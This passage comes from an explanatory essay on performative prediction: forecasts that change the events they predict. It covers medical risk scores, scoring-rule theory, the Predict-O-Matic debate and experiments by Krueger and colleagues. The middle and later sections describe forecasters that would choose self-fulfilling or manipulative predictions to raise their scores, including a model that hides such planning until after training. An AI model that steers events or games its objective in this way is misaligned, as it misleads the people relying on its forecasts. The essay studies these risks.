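where x is what the forecaster knows about a person, p the forecast, y the outcome and ε now a small permitted error. If the only test is c = 1, the forecasts merely have to be right on average, which is what the 1954 papers asked for. Other tests can demand the same within particular groups, or among people who received similar forecasts.

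One algorithm that achieves this, K29, records its past errors, y − p. For a new case, it looks for a forecast at which the weighted sum of these errors is zero, where each error's weight depends on how closely the old case and forecast resemble the new case and the forecast being considered. If no such forecast exists, it forecasts 0 or 1, depending on the direction of the errors. Either way, the next error can't reinforce the earlier ones, however people respond to the forecast. The average error over n cases therefore shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n. After these n cases, the finished predictor picks one of its n earlier forecasting rules at random for each new person.

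So Morgenstern was wrong if "accurate" means calibrated, at least while people keep reacting in the same way. But calibration is a weak requirement. Perdomo gives an example in which the chance of an event is p + 0.01 when the forecast p is at most 0.5, and p − 0.01 when it is higher, so no single forecast is ever right. But a predictor that switches at random between 0.5 and a very slightly higher number can be calibrated as closely as desired, by any test that varies continuously with the forecast. That predictor explains none of the variation in outcomes, and its squared loss is about 0.25, the same as always forecasting 0.5 for a fair coin. A constant forecast of 0 would have a loss of only 0.01, because the event would then happen 1% of the time.

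Perdomo concludes that a good predictor has to steer outcomes as well as match them. But in his example a constant forecast of 1 also has a loss of 0.01. If the event is that a student graduates, a forecast that no one will graduate does as well as a forecast that everyone will. The designers could instead use a loss that rewards graduation itself, an option Perdomo mentions. They would then have to specify what they want from the world, which Russell thinks people do badly.

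### A cancer score that harms patients and stays accurate

Judging a medical risk score by its accuracy alone can harm patients. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical hospital that gives radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer. Because the treatment has side effects, the hospital decides to reserve it for those likely to live longest. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour is growing. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so they lose the treatment, even though theirs are the tumours that respond to it.

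Suppose, with invented numbers, that the two kinds of tumour are equally common. Of patients with slow-growing tumours, 60% survive six months with or without treatment. Of patients with fast-growing tumours, 40% survive six months with treatment and 20% without it. The new policy then lowers overall six-month survival from 50% to 40%.

Hospitals often check a risk score by its AUC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen survivor had a lower predicted risk of death than a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counting half. Here the AUC rises from 0.60 to 0.71 because the patients whom the score marked as likely to die now die more often.

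van Amsterdam and colleagues prove when this happens in a deliberately simple model. Treatment, outcome and the patient's relevant feature each have two possible values. Before the score, the hospital treated everyone or no one, and afterwards it treats only patients whose predicted probability is above a threshold. If treatment goes to those with a good outlook and never makes survival less likely, the AUC can't fall. The new policy does harm if it takes treatment from a group that benefits, or gives it to a group that it hurts. How accurate the score was on old records appears in neither condition, so an impressive validation study offers no protection.

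A change in AUC can therefore be good or bad news, depending on what the hospital did before.

| Who gets treatment under the score | Policy before the score | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with a good outlook | Treat everyone | Harm | Benefit |
| Patients with a good outlook | Treat no one | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients at high risk | Treat everyone | Benefit | Harm |
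| Patients at high risk | Treat no one | Harm | Benefit |

In simulations, van Amsterdam and colleagues found harmful scores whose AUC rose by more than 0.1. These cases didn't require unusually strong treatments or large differences between groups in how well they worked.

A loss of calibration isn't enough for the hospital to decide whether to withdraw the score. In the radiotherapy example, the score predicts 40% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, but only 20% survive after the change. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a score can stay calibrated after deployment only if it changed nobody's treatment or changed it only where treatment made no difference, so a score that saves lives also loses its calibration.

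Retraining, the natural repair, can make matters worse. The radiotherapy score would predict 20% for fast-growing tumours if it were fitted to the new records, and it would be perfectly calibrated. The hospital would keep withholding treatment from the same patients, now with no statistical warning. Perdomo and colleagues would call this score stable.

Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, describe a hypothetical case. A model trained on records from 2015 to 2020 gives a 9% chance of survival to a patient with severe lung failure who has had a stem-cell transplant. The hospital offers ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, only to patients with at least a 10% chance. Such patients therefore go without ECMO and die, and the model retrained on their records predicts a 0% chance. If ECMO improves, the records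 won't show it, because none of these patients receives it.

Retraining can also spoil a score that works. Balcarcel and colleagues give the example of a warning that a patient's blood pressure will soon collapse. Doctors respond with fluids and drugs, the collapse doesn't happen, and the warning looks like a false alarm. *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2024) simulates retraining a model on patients whom its warnings saved. The model learns to predict low risk for similar patients and stops giving the warnings, so bad outcomes rise again.

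### What hospitals have measured

These medical examples are hypothetical or simulated, so they don't show how many patients deployed scores have harmed. The lack of such counts is weak evidence of safety, because few people have looked for harm. Boeken and colleagues cite a review of the medical AI devices that the US Food and Drug Administration approved from 2015 to 2020, which found hardly any evaluations done after deployment.

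The closest evidence concerns doctors' prognoses for patients in a coma. If doctors expect no recovery and withdraw life support, the patient dies and nobody can find out whether the prognosis was wrong. *Can we learn from hidden mistakes?* examines this problem. *Multimodal assessment improves neuroprognosis performance in clinically unresponsive critical-care patients* acknowledges that such deaths can make a prognostic test look more accurate than it is, and that its own correction for this bias may be incomplete.

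Some patients recover against expectations. A review, *Factors influencing withdrawal of life-sustaining treatments*, mentions people who survived and recovered well after doctors delayed withdrawal to allow organ donation. It also cites a study in which 14.5% of patients who arrived with the lowest possible score on the standard coma scale had a favourable outcome six months later, so an early bad sign isn't conclusive. We can't tell from this figure how many of the patients who died after withdrawal would have lived.

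There is also evidence on the other side. *Prognostic value of 'late' electroencephalography recordings in patients with cardiopulmonal resuscitation* describes a hospital that usually observed cardiac-arrest patients for at least seven days and combined several tests before deciding whether to withdraw life support. Some patients with a poor prognosis stayed on life support, and long-term follow-up found no unexpected late recovery among them. They may have differed from the patients who died after withdrawal, but the result suggests that slow, careful prognosis reduces the danger.

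Assigning forecasts at random would show more clearly whether they change the outcome. In a 1968 school experiment, which King and Mertens recount, Robert Rosenthal and Lenore Jacobson chose about 20% of the pupils at random and told their teachers that tests showed these children were about to make remarkable progress. Eight months later, the chosen children had gained more in IQ than the others. Later researchers have warned against overstating the size of such effects.

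Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, turn the same idea into a general test. Assign one of two predictions to each case at random, then compare the outcomes. If α₀ and α₁ are the chances of the outcome under the two predictions, each group needs at least about

N = 3.841 × [2(α₀ + α₁) − (α₀ + α₁)²] / [2(α₀ − α₁)²]

cases for detection at the usual 5% significance level. If the prediction moves the outcome from 20% to 30%, that is 144 cases per group. If it moves it from 20% to 21%, it is about 12,500. The simplest form of the test also assumes that the prediction affects everyone alike, so it could miss a score that helps some patients and harms as many others.

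Few hospitals would give doctors random predictions that patients will die. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend giving the score to some randomly chosen care-givers and not to others, then comparing how their patients do. This measures the outcome that matters to the hospital, but Balcarcel and colleagues warn that such trials are expensive and can take years, by which time the score may be out of date.

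### Asking what each treatment would do

The radiotherapy score is little more than a table with two numbers in it. It has no goal, and its training never rewarded it for shortening anyone's life. The harm comes from the hospital asking for an accurate forecast of survival when it needed to know who would live longer with treatment. Accuracy was a misspecified objective in Russell's sense, although the people applying the threshold made all the decisions. A more capable predictor wouldn't have helped, because it would only have forecast survival more accurately.

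It would be better to ask for two forecasts per patient, one with the treatment and one without it. In the invented figures, the forecast for slow-growing tumours is 60% either way, while for fast-growing ones it is 40% with treatment and 20% without. The patients with fast-growing tumours should therefore get the radiotherapy. Kehrenberg and colleagues suggest that the bank could similarly ask how likely a customer is to default at each interest rate.

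Van Amsterdam et al. and Balcarcel et al. both recommend forecasts of this kind, known as prediction under intervention. These forecasts are harder to get right than ordinary ones because each patient in the old records received only one treatment, and doctors had reasons for choosing it. If doctors gave radiotherapy mostly to patients who seemed strong enough to bear it, and nobody recorded how strong the patients seemed, the treatment will look better than it is. Randomised trials avoid this problem. Without them, the modeller has to assume that the records contain everything that affected both the doctors' choices and the patients' survival.

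## A forecaster rewarded for being right about events it can influence

The hospital's survival score could not search for ways to make patients easier to predict. A more capable forecaster might work out that its forecasts change events. If it aimed to score well for accuracy, it would then have a reason to choose forecasts for their effects on those events.

The AI safety researcher Abram Demski explored this possibility in an October 2019 short story, "The Parable of Predict-O-Matic", about a machine that answers questions by predicting what will happen. In the story, people act on the machine's answers, so some answers may be self-fulfilling. If several answers could come true in this way, the machine will make fewer errors by giving one that leaves the world more predictable. And if the machine, or some part of it, has an aim of its own, it can give whichever self-fulfilling answer serves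 that aim.

### Whether the predictor needs a model of itself

John Maxwell (2019), in *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)*, replied that an ordinary predictor would probably do none of this, because learning algorithms treat data about themselves like any other data. A machine that reads about a device called Predict-O-Matic will model it as it would a weather station, without identifying the device as itself.

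Maxwell contrasts this with a stock analyst who expects a company's shares to be overpriced for at least another month. Before publishing that forecast, the analyst realises that it would make investors sell, scraps it, and looks for one that will still be right after people have read it. Maxwell sees no reason why a predictor would do this extra search unless somebody built it in. The predictor also can't use its own answer while still computing it. If it simulated itself, the simulation would need to contain another simulation, and so on without end.

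Evan Hubinger, another safety researcher, objected that training favours simple models. If the data contain enough information about the machine, it needs both a way of making predictions and a description of something that makes the same predictions. Using one piece of machinery for both is simpler than storing it twice, and a machine that did this would in effect recognise itself. Maxwell answered that a compression program has no special advantage when it compresses its own source code, but neither persuaded the other.

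Self-fulfilling predictions may not require self-recognition. Maxwell had offered a prize for explaining how his machine could still go wrong, and a commenter called Bunthut won it. In Bunthut's example, the machine represents the box it runs in as a separate device, one that makes self-fulfilling predictions which maximise the number of paperclips. The owner asks how likely some digital records are to survive for a century. That depends on how carefully the owner looks after them, which depends on the box's prediction. People who distrust digital records use more paper, and so more paperclips, so the machine predicts that the box will give the lowest probability that would come true once announced. That probability is therefore also the correct answer, and the machine outputs it. This makes the machine's mistaken description of the box accurate, even though the machine was never designed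 to maximise paperclips.

Maxwell's follow-up, *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren't Always About Self-Awareness* (2019), describes simpler routes to self-fulfilling predictions. A machine might predict by drafting a story about the future and revising it until it seems plausible. If the story includes a forecaster with a perfect record, the machine may keep revising both the forecast and the events until they agree. Repeated use could have a similar effect if users keep asking the same question and each new answer accounts for their reaction to the last one. The answers may eventually settle on one that stays accurate after users hear it. Demski described a person who often asks the machine what he will do next and then usually does it. His behaviour becomes more regular, and the machine increasingly makes the predictions he is most likely to follow.

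Vanessa Kosoy, a researcher who also commented on Maxwell's essay, gave a numerical example of such a loop. When the machine predicts A, A follows 99% of the time, and when it predicts B, B always follows. The machine doesn't account for the effect of its predictions. It estimates how often each outcome happens and predicts each one that often. If it starts by predicting B half the time, B happens 50.5% of the time, so its estimate for B rises and it predicts B more often. Eventually it always predicts B. This results from the one-point difference in how reliably the predictions fulfil themselves, even though the machine never compares the two outcomes.

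### Why the highest-scoring forecast is usually wrong

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that when a forecast can influence the event, even a predictor that did try to get the best possible score usually wouldn't give a forecast that comes true.

Let p be the announced probability of an event, and f(p) the chance that the forecaster thinks the event will have after the announcement. A forecast is a fixed point if f(p) = p. Let G(p) be the average score of a forecast p that turns out to be accurate, and g(p) the slope of G. For any strictly proper scoring rule, G curves upward, and the average score of a forecast p when the true chance is q is

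S(p, q) = G(p) + g(p)(q − p).

If the forecast influences the event, then q = f(p), and the score changes with the forecast at the rate

g′(p)(f(p) − p) + f′(p)g(p).

The first product is the fitting term and the second is the influence term. At a fixed point the fitting term is zero, so a slightly different forecast will score higher unless the influence term, f′(p)g(p), is zero too. The influence term is zero if the forecast has no influence at that point, or if p is the forecast at which accurate forecasters score worst, which is 50% under the logarithmic and quadratic scores. Oesterheld and colleagues show that these exceptions are rare. If one draws f at random from a broad family of smooth functions, the probability that a best forecast strictly between 0 and 1 is also a fixed point is zero.

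*Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points* (2022), an essay that grew into the paper, explains the result by comparing the forecaster to a trader. The trader buys tickets that pay $1 if a certain candidate wins, at every price up to the candidate's true chance. By then the trader owns a lot of tickets. If paying slightly too much for another ticket makes a win more likely, the gain on the tickets already owned may outweigh the loss on the new one, so the price the trader will pay no longer shows what the trader believes.

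The rate of change is zero at a best forecast, which gives the size of the error:

p − f(p) = f′(p) × g(p)/g′(p).

Under the quadratic score, g(p)/g′(p) is p − 0.5, so the error can't exceed half the forecast's influence. In the coin example, the influence was 0.25 and the optimal forecast was 0.9, so the error was 0.25 × 0.4, or ten percentage points. Under the logarithmic score, the error is at most about 0.22 times the influence, which is between five and six percentage points with the coin example's influence.

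The direction of the error depends on how the forecast influences the event. Chan (2022) compares two kinds of influence in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*. When an event's probability moves towards the forecast, the highest-scoring forecasts are too extreme. They are too moderate when a confident forecast makes the event less certain, as when supporters of a candidate expected to win easily stay at home on election day.

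Chan also considers fining the forecaster after an audit. Suppose an event has a 70% chance, and announcing a forecast moves this chance a quarter of the way towards the forecast. Under the quadratic score, the forecast with the best expected score is then 80%. A heavy enough fine for inaccuracy can bring it down to 71%, but no fine brings it to exactly 70%. Chan leaves open how to fine an algorithm.

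### Choosing a better scoring rule

If there are only two outcomes and designers know a limit on the forecast's influence, they can make the error as small as they like. They need a rule for which g(p)/g′(p) is small everywhere. One such rule has g(p) = e^(Kp), which makes the ratio 1/K. If the influence is at most 0.25 and K is 25, the error is at most one percentage point.

The drawback is that accuracy affects the score heavily for some forecasts and hardly at all for others. With K at 25, a misreport of a given size lowers the expected score about 268,000 times as much when the true chance is 75% as when it is 25%. Oesterheld and colleagues warn that a model trained this way may forecast badly where errors barely affect its score. They also prove that no other formula avoids the problem, because under every rule with such a guarantee, this disparity grows exponentially as the permitted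 error shrinks.

With three or more outcomes, no scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small in every situation where the influence stays below a given limit. For three outcomes, the proof can be pictured on a triangular map, where each point is a set of probabilities and its height is the average score of an accurate forecast. A rule can heavily penalize reporting a point uphill or downhill of the truth, but a forecaster loses very little by reporting a point at the same height, a little way along the contour. If people respond to this sideways misreport in a way that moves the true probabilities uphill, the forecaster gains more than it loses. A rule could prevent this only by bending the contours sharply, and a contour that encloses much of the map can't bend sharply all the way round. With two outcomes, the map is a line, so there is no sideways direction in which to misreport.

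This rules out a perfect scoring rule, but it doesn't show that the best available rule would be bad. When the influence is weak, the proof's lower bound on the error is only about 0.013 times the influence.

Ordinary scoring rules can do much worse than that, as a simulation by Oesterheld and colleagues shows. They generated 1,000 random worlds, each with five possible outcomes. In each world, a forecast that was certain of one outcome led to a randomly chosen set of actual probabilities, and a mixed forecast led to the corresponding mixture of those sets. They then searched each world for the forecast with the highest quadratic score. They stopped 52 searches after two minutes, which left 948 cases.

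The average error, measured as the square root of the summed squared differences between the forecast and the true probabilities, was 0.100. That is roughly the error when one outcome's probability is seven percentage points too high and another's is seven too low. The error was above 0.138 in a quarter of the cases. The forecast's average distance from the fixed point was larger, at 0.152, because the forecast had also moved the true probabilities. Errors tended to be bigger where the forecast had more influence and where the fixed point was far from giving all five outcomes equal chances. Real events may respond to forecasts much less than these random worlds did, so the figures show only that large errors don't require a specially designed example.

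### A forecast of a bank run

Accuracy alone can't settle which forecast to give when several would come true. Oesterheld and colleagues show this with the newspaper's forecast of a bank run. If the newspaper publishes a probability of p, the chance of a run becomes

f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

The product is zero at 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9, so each of these forecasts is accurate once published. The table gives the average logarithmic loss for each of them and for the best forecast at each end of the scale.

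| Published chance of a run | Actual chance after publication | Average loss in nats | Part of the loss due to inaccuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.055 | 0.086 | 0.301 | 0.008 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.325 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.673 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.325 | 0 |
| 0.973 | 0.937 | 0.252 | 0.018 |

Among the accurate forecasts, 0.1 and 0.9 earn the same expected logarithmic score, and both do better than 0.6. The expected score of an accurate forecast depends only on how predictable the outcome is, so the forecaster is rewarded equally whether the bank has a 90% chance of failing or a 90% chance of surviving. Any other scoring rule that treats the two outcomes alike would also produce a tie.

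A lopsided rule can break the tie and still be strictly proper. If an accurate forecast of p scores p² on average, the forecast of 0.9 scores 0.81 and the forecast of 0.1 scores 0.01. If it scores (1 − p)² on average, those results are reversed. Designers could choose a rule that favours the bank's survival, but they would then be specifying which outcome they want as well as asking for accuracy, and Russell's doubts about whether people can specify what they want well would apply again.

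A forecaster that optimized only its logarithmic score would publish a 0.973 chance of a run rather than an accurate forecast. Near 0.9, raising the forecast by one point raises the chance of a run by 0.64 points, whereas near 0.1, lowering the forecast by one point lowers that chance by only 0.40 points. Exaggeration therefore improves the score more when the forecast is high. The best low forecast has a loss only 0.049 nats higher, but that is enough for the forecaster to choose the forecast that makes a run probable.

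### Searching for a score or fitting outcomes

The newspaper could get a different result with the same scoring rule. Suppose it publishes forecasts for many similar banks, counts how many suffer runs, and publishes the observed frequency as its next forecast. If it starts at 50%, runs occur at 47.6% of the banks. It then publishes 47.6%, and runs occur at 44.6%. After ten rounds the forecast has fallen to 11.6%, and it continues to fall towards 10%. If the newspaper starts at 70%, runs occur at 71.8% of the banks, and its forecasts climb towards 90%. The fixed point at 60% is unstable because any small departure from it grows with each round.

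The difference is that this newspaper, like the lender that kept retraining its credit model, treats the latest outcomes as fixed. Treutlein and Hudson prove in *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions* that such a procedure can settle only at a fixed point. It will settle at one where the event's probability moves less than one-for-one with the forecast, if it starts close enough and adjusts the forecast in small enough steps.

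So the newspaper's starting forecast determines which accurate forecast it ends up with. A 90% forecast reached by accident is just as bad for depositors as one reached by searching for a high score. But someone who understood the situation could make sure the newspaper started below 60%, and retraining would then lead to the safer result. A forecaster that compared the scores of all possible forecasts would publish 0.973 wherever it started.

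The last column of the table shows each forecast's regret, which is its loss minus the lowest loss that any forecast could have had on the same outcomes. All three accurate forecasts have zero regret, even though one of them makes a run nine times as likely as another. If designers judge a forecaster by its regret, it gains nothing by making the world more predictable, because that lowers both its loss and the lowest possible loss.

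A prediction market, where traders buy and sell tickets like those in the example above, can work in much the same way. Oesterheld and colleagues show that its prices end up close to a fixed point if every trader is small, because no single trader then gains much by moving the price. A trader with a large stake might still find it worthwhile to do so.

### Beliefs that affect their own truth

Philosophers have studied a version of this problem in which a belief can affect whether it is true, even if nobody announces it. For example, believing "I'm confident" can make a person more confident, as LessWrong's *Self Fulfilling/Refuting Prophecies* points out. In 2013 the philosopher Hilary Greaves described several cases of this kind and asked which beliefs would be rational if accuracy were all that mattered.

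In one case, Bob is about to jump across a chasm, and his chance of success equals his confidence that he will succeed, so any degree of confidence is accurate. But accuracy scores are best at the extremes, so being certain he will fall scores as well as being certain he will make it. In another case, Alice's boss dislikes confident people, and her chance of promotion is one minus her confidence that she will get it. The only accurate belief is 50%, which also has the best score.

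In the most troubling case, Emily can plainly see a child playing on the grass, and ten other children in a summerhouse can read her mind. If x is her confidence that there is a child in front of her, each of the ten will come out with probability 1 − x/2. If Emily is certain that the child is there (x = 1), each of the others has a 50% chance of coming out, and her total squared error averages 10 × 0.25, or 2.5. If she is certain that no child is there (x = 0), all ten will come out, and she can predict that perfectly. Her total error is then only 1, which comes entirely from her false belief about the child on the grass.

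Most people would call that denial irrational, although it makes Emily's beliefs more accurate overall. Greaves's example needs beliefs about several things at once, but Oesterheld and colleagues show that the same conflict can arise for a single forecast. They also connect the philosophical theories with the two kinds of forecaster. An "evidential" theory, which takes into account everything that tends to accompany a belief, favors whichever belief has the best score. A "causal" theory of the type Greaves discusses takes the outcome as given and rejects a belief if another would fit that outcome better, so only a fixed point is stable. Greaves thinks a version of the causal theory handles most of the cases well, but not all.

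### Whether fitting can produce a searcher

A system trained to fit data might still learn to search for ways to make its predictions more accurate, and *Some reasons why a predictor wants to be a consequentialist* argues that this is natural to expect. A strong predictor makes thousands of small choices, such as which inputs to examine and which calculations to run first, and training has shaped all of them to improve its predictions. Once the system is capable enough to see that it could also get more computing power, or give answers that change events, it would probably use those options to improve its predictions too. The essay presents this as a default assumption, without claiming certainty.

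A commenter replied that the essay had mixed up two quantities. Let L_m(μ) be the loss of model μ on the data that arise when people use model m. A searcher tries to lower L_μ(μ), where the data change with the model. Ordinary training lowers L_m(μ) while m stays fixed. According to the commenter, what training really selects for is closer to

L_μ(μ) − min_k L_μ(k),

the model's loss minus the lowest loss that any model k could have had on the same data. This is the regret from the bank example, so a model gains nothing by making its data easier.

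The essay's author accepted that the training data would be fixed, but thought that a capable model could work out how to influence events without practice. Until it had the chance to do so, it would have the same loss as a harmless model. The commenter answered that this is also true of a model that predicts well throughout training and afterwards only displays a picture of a paperclip, so the argument gives no particular reason to expect a model that manipulates the world. Training also works in small steps, so it would have to produce a clumsy manipulator before a skilled one. The clumsy one would sometimes mistake training for real use and sacrifice accuracy for influence, and training would then weaken whatever had caused the mistake.

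The commenter's last point is a good reason to doubt that a model would develop manipulation gradually, as long as early attempts make its predictions worse. It is less reassuring if the model learns planning skills for honest prediction and doesn't use them to influence events until after training, because no clumsy attempts would have appeared during training. Neither side had experimental evidence.

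Their exchange also assumed that the training data were fixed. Lukas Finnveden, commenting on Maxwell's essay, described developers who let a machine predict the future, wait to see what happens, and train it on the result. They might think of this as ordinary fitting, and they may be right if the training method calculates each adjustment as though the outcomes were fixed. But if the method makes random changes to the machine and keeps the ones that make its predictions more accurate, Finnveden expected it to find predictions that make themselves come true.

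## Training methods that let a predictor gain by changing its data

Finnveden's expectation has some experimental support. Krueger and colleagues ran three small experiments in which a learner could improve its score by changing its data. Learners mostly didn't do this under ordinary training, but they often did when training included a step that copied the best performers.

### A wrong prediction that makes the next one easier

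In the simplest experiment, a learner predicts two random numbers at every step, and its loss is the squared error. Both numbers average zero, so predicting zero for each would be best if predictions didn't affect the data. But whenever the learner predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number is exactly zero at the next step. If both numbers otherwise have a variance of 1, always predicting zero for both gives an average loss of 2 per step. Always predicting zero for the first and slightly more than 0.5 for the second lowers the average loss to about 1.25, all of it from the second number.

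Ordinary gradient descent does not find this reduction in loss. It compares each prediction with the number that came up and moves the prediction a little closer to it. A wrong prediction lowers the loss one step later, on a different number, and the gradient calculation does not connect that later loss to the earlier prediction. Gradient descent therefore follows the fitting term and ignores the influence term.

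Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which engineers normally use to tune settings such as the learning rate, which controls how much each update changes a model. The method trains many learners in parallel. Every T steps, it ranks them, replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth, and randomly alters every learner's settings. In this experiment, the ranking depended on each learner's loss at the last of those steps. A high learning rate makes a learner's predictions follow the most recent random numbers, so it will sometimes predict more than 0.5 by accident. If this happens just before the ranking, the learner's loss falls, and the program is more likely to copy it along with its wrong prediction.

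Large populations of learners often settled on the wrong prediction with the copying, but learners almost never did without it. The effect was stronger in bigger populations, which are more likely to contain a lucky outlier, and with shorter intervals between rounds of copying. No learner had to represent the link between its prediction and the next number, because the selection step responded to that link on its own.

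### A game against one's own past

The other small experiment uses the prisoner's dilemma. In the usual game, each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, yet both would do better if both cooperated than if both defected. In this experiment, a single learner plays against its own previous move.

| Previous move | Reward for cooperating now | Reward for defecting now |
|---|---|---|
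| Cooperated | 0 | 0.5 |
| Defected | −1 | −0.5 |

Defecting always earns 0.5 more in the current round and 1 less in the next. The researchers set the learner to count only the current round's reward, so it should always defect. Defection is the good result in this test, because a learner that truly ignores later rounds has no reason to change the conditions it will meet in them.

The basic learner defected, as expected, but population-based training often produced cooperation, even when the program copied learners after every move, which leaves no time for cooperating to raise a learner's reward before the ranking. Krueger and colleagues give an example with five cooperators, each earning 0. One switches to defecting, earns 0.5, and the program copies it over another learner. In the next round the copy earns 0.5, because the learner it replaced had cooperated, while the original earns −0.5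 and comes last. The program therefore overwrites one defector with another, and defection doesn't spread. A round later both defectors earn −0.5, which puts them at risk of replacement.

Krueger and colleagues suspected two causes, a longer time horizon and a misleading correlation, and tested each separately. To test the time horizon, they replaced the copying with an outer learning process that maximised total reward over the last T moves. Cooperation appeared only when T was greater than 1.

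The experiment used Q-learning to test the correlation. Q-learning here just keeps an average of the rewards each move has earned. If the previous move had been cooperation half the time, the averages would be 0 for defecting and −0.5 for cooperating. But a learner that mostly repeats itself usually cooperates after cooperating, which earns 0, and defects after defecting, which earns −0.5. So cooperation can come to look as good as defection, although it earns less in any given round. In three of the five runs the paper first presents, the learner kept cooperating 80–90% of the time.

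In the larger set of runs, 10 of 30 learners ended up mostly cooperating, and only because the researchers had started each learner with one made-up memory of a bad result from defecting and a first round that followed cooperation. Without that setup, the learner always ended up defecting. Once the mistake had formed, it lasted even in runs of 50,000 steps. Making a learner count only immediate rewards is therefore not quite enough to guarantee that it behaves as if later rounds didn't matter.

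### A simulated news feed

The last experiment is closer to a real product. It has ten types of user and ten types of article, and a small neural network predicts which article each visitor will click. Users become more or less likely to return depending on how much the top article interests them. Seeing a type of article at the top also increases their interest in that type. The audience therefore changes no matter what the network does, and the experiment measures whether copying the most accurate networks makes the audience change more.

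Krueger and colleagues ran 20 trials with copying and 20 without, matching the random starting conditions. Each trial had 20 networks, and in the trials with copying the program selected the most accurate every ten steps. With copying, accuracy rose faster, the mix of users and their interests shifted faster, and interests shifted further overall. The audience typically shrank to a single type of user within a few hundred steps.

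Faster learning alone might cause faster drift, so the researchers also compared networks at equal accuracy. The networks trained with copying caused less drift than the others below about 60% accuracy and more above it. Krueger and colleagues take this to mean that only fairly strong predictors can gain by changing their data. The pattern also held only when the mix of users started out roughly even and changed faster than individual users' interests.

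The proposed remedy is context swapping. Several learners each start in their own instance of the environment, and every learner moves to the next instance after each step. If a learner makes a wrong prediction to simplify the next number, another learner gets the easy number and rises in the ranking at the first one's expense. In the two small experiments, this reduced the unwanted behaviour almost to the level seen without copying. The main exception was the dilemma with ten learners and copying after every move, where cooperation still occurred up to 20% of the time.

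Context swapping did not work in the news feed. Each network shapes its own audience, so the twenty audiences eventually differ, and a network that has learned one audience does poorly on the next. Swapping slowed learning in networks trained without copying, and made no significant difference to the drift in networks trained with copying. The remedy also needs many separate copies of the environment. A company could perhaps create them by dividing its users into groups, but this isn't possible when forecasting a general election, because there is only one.

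We can't infer from these experiments how common such behaviour is in practice. In the two small tests, influence worked like a switch that a learner could hit by accident, and the learner benefited at the next step. A forecast usually has a weaker and slower effect on a real event, so selection would need far more rounds to favour forecasts that influence events. But none of these learners could have worked out the effect by reasoning, as a strong language model might.

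Evidence from working systems is scarce. In *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future*, Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues (2024) knew of no dataset in which anyone had detected a model's predictions shifting its later data. Their detector divides incoming cases into groups, predicts "yes" for some groups and "no" for the others, and regularly reverses the assignment. If cases of some kind become more common whenever they receive a particular prediction, the predictions are probably the cause. They had to test the detector on artificial data and on real datasets to which they had added the effect. It usually detected strong effects, but it raised false alarms up to 20% of the time when there was no effect. The operator must also replace some of the model's real predictions with arbitrary ones to use it.

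### Language models that learn from real events

Since 2025, several groups have trained language models to forecast news events by rewarding them for accuracy. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) began with 10,000 yes-or-no questions from Polymarket, a website where people bet on events. For each question, they picked a random date before the question closed and gave the model news headlines from before that date. The model wrote out its reasoning and stated a probability. Its reward was minus the squared difference between that probability and the result, which was 1 for yes and 0 for no. Training then made the model more likely to produce the kind of reasoning that had led to high rewards. The model saw the questions in date order, and saw each one only once because on a second pass it would already have learned the answer.

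In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) instead froze a collection of news articles at a certain date and had a program use them to write questions about what would happen next. They used a separate language model with access to later articles to determine what had happened. The forecasting model gave four answers to each question, and training favoured those with a better logarithmic score than the average of the four. The 5,120 training questions had forecast dates up to January 2025, and the test questions all came later.

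The table gives the average squared error, known as the Brier score. Lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25.

| Model and test | Before training | After training | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 billion parameters, 1,265 Polymarket questions | 0.215 | 0.190 | OpenAI's o1 0.202, Polymarket's own prices 0.151 |
| 32 billion parameters, 293 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus | 0.247 | 0.179 | A related model with 235 billion parameters 0.211 |

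The 0.190 comes from combining seven answers, after further training on 100,000 generated questions.

These were small models, and AI forecasting has since improved. Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on traditional forecasting questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) describes a contest in which ten professional forecasters finished ahead of a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a margin that could easily be due to chance. Forecasts this good are worth acting on, which makes them more likely to affect events.

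In the 2025 work, a common training method called GRPO made the model's forecasts too extreme, even though the forecasts affected nothing. GRPO compares the scores of several answers to the same question and divides the differences by their spread, so that every question carries similar weight. Suppose forecasts are scored by squared error, an event has a 90% chance, and the model gives two answers, 0.9 and 1.0. If the event happens, 1.0 scores better by 0.01. If it doesn't, 1.0 scores worse by 0.19. On average 0.9 scores better, since 0.1 × 0.19 is more than 0.9 × 0.01. But after the division both differences count equally, and 1.0 scores better nine times in ten, so training pushes the model towards certainty. The division in effect replaces squared error, which rewards honest probabilities, with a score that doesn't. With this method, 39% of the model's forecasts were below 10% or above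 90%, and many were exactly 0 or 1. When Turtel and colleagues removed the division, the share fell to 8%.

### Whether these forecasts could affect their own scores

In both projects, every event was over before training began. Whether the model gave a candidate a 5% or a 95% chance of winning an election, the recorded winner would be the same, so the influence term is zero, as it is for any archive. By its own account, the 2026 project did not evaluate feedback from forecasts in use.

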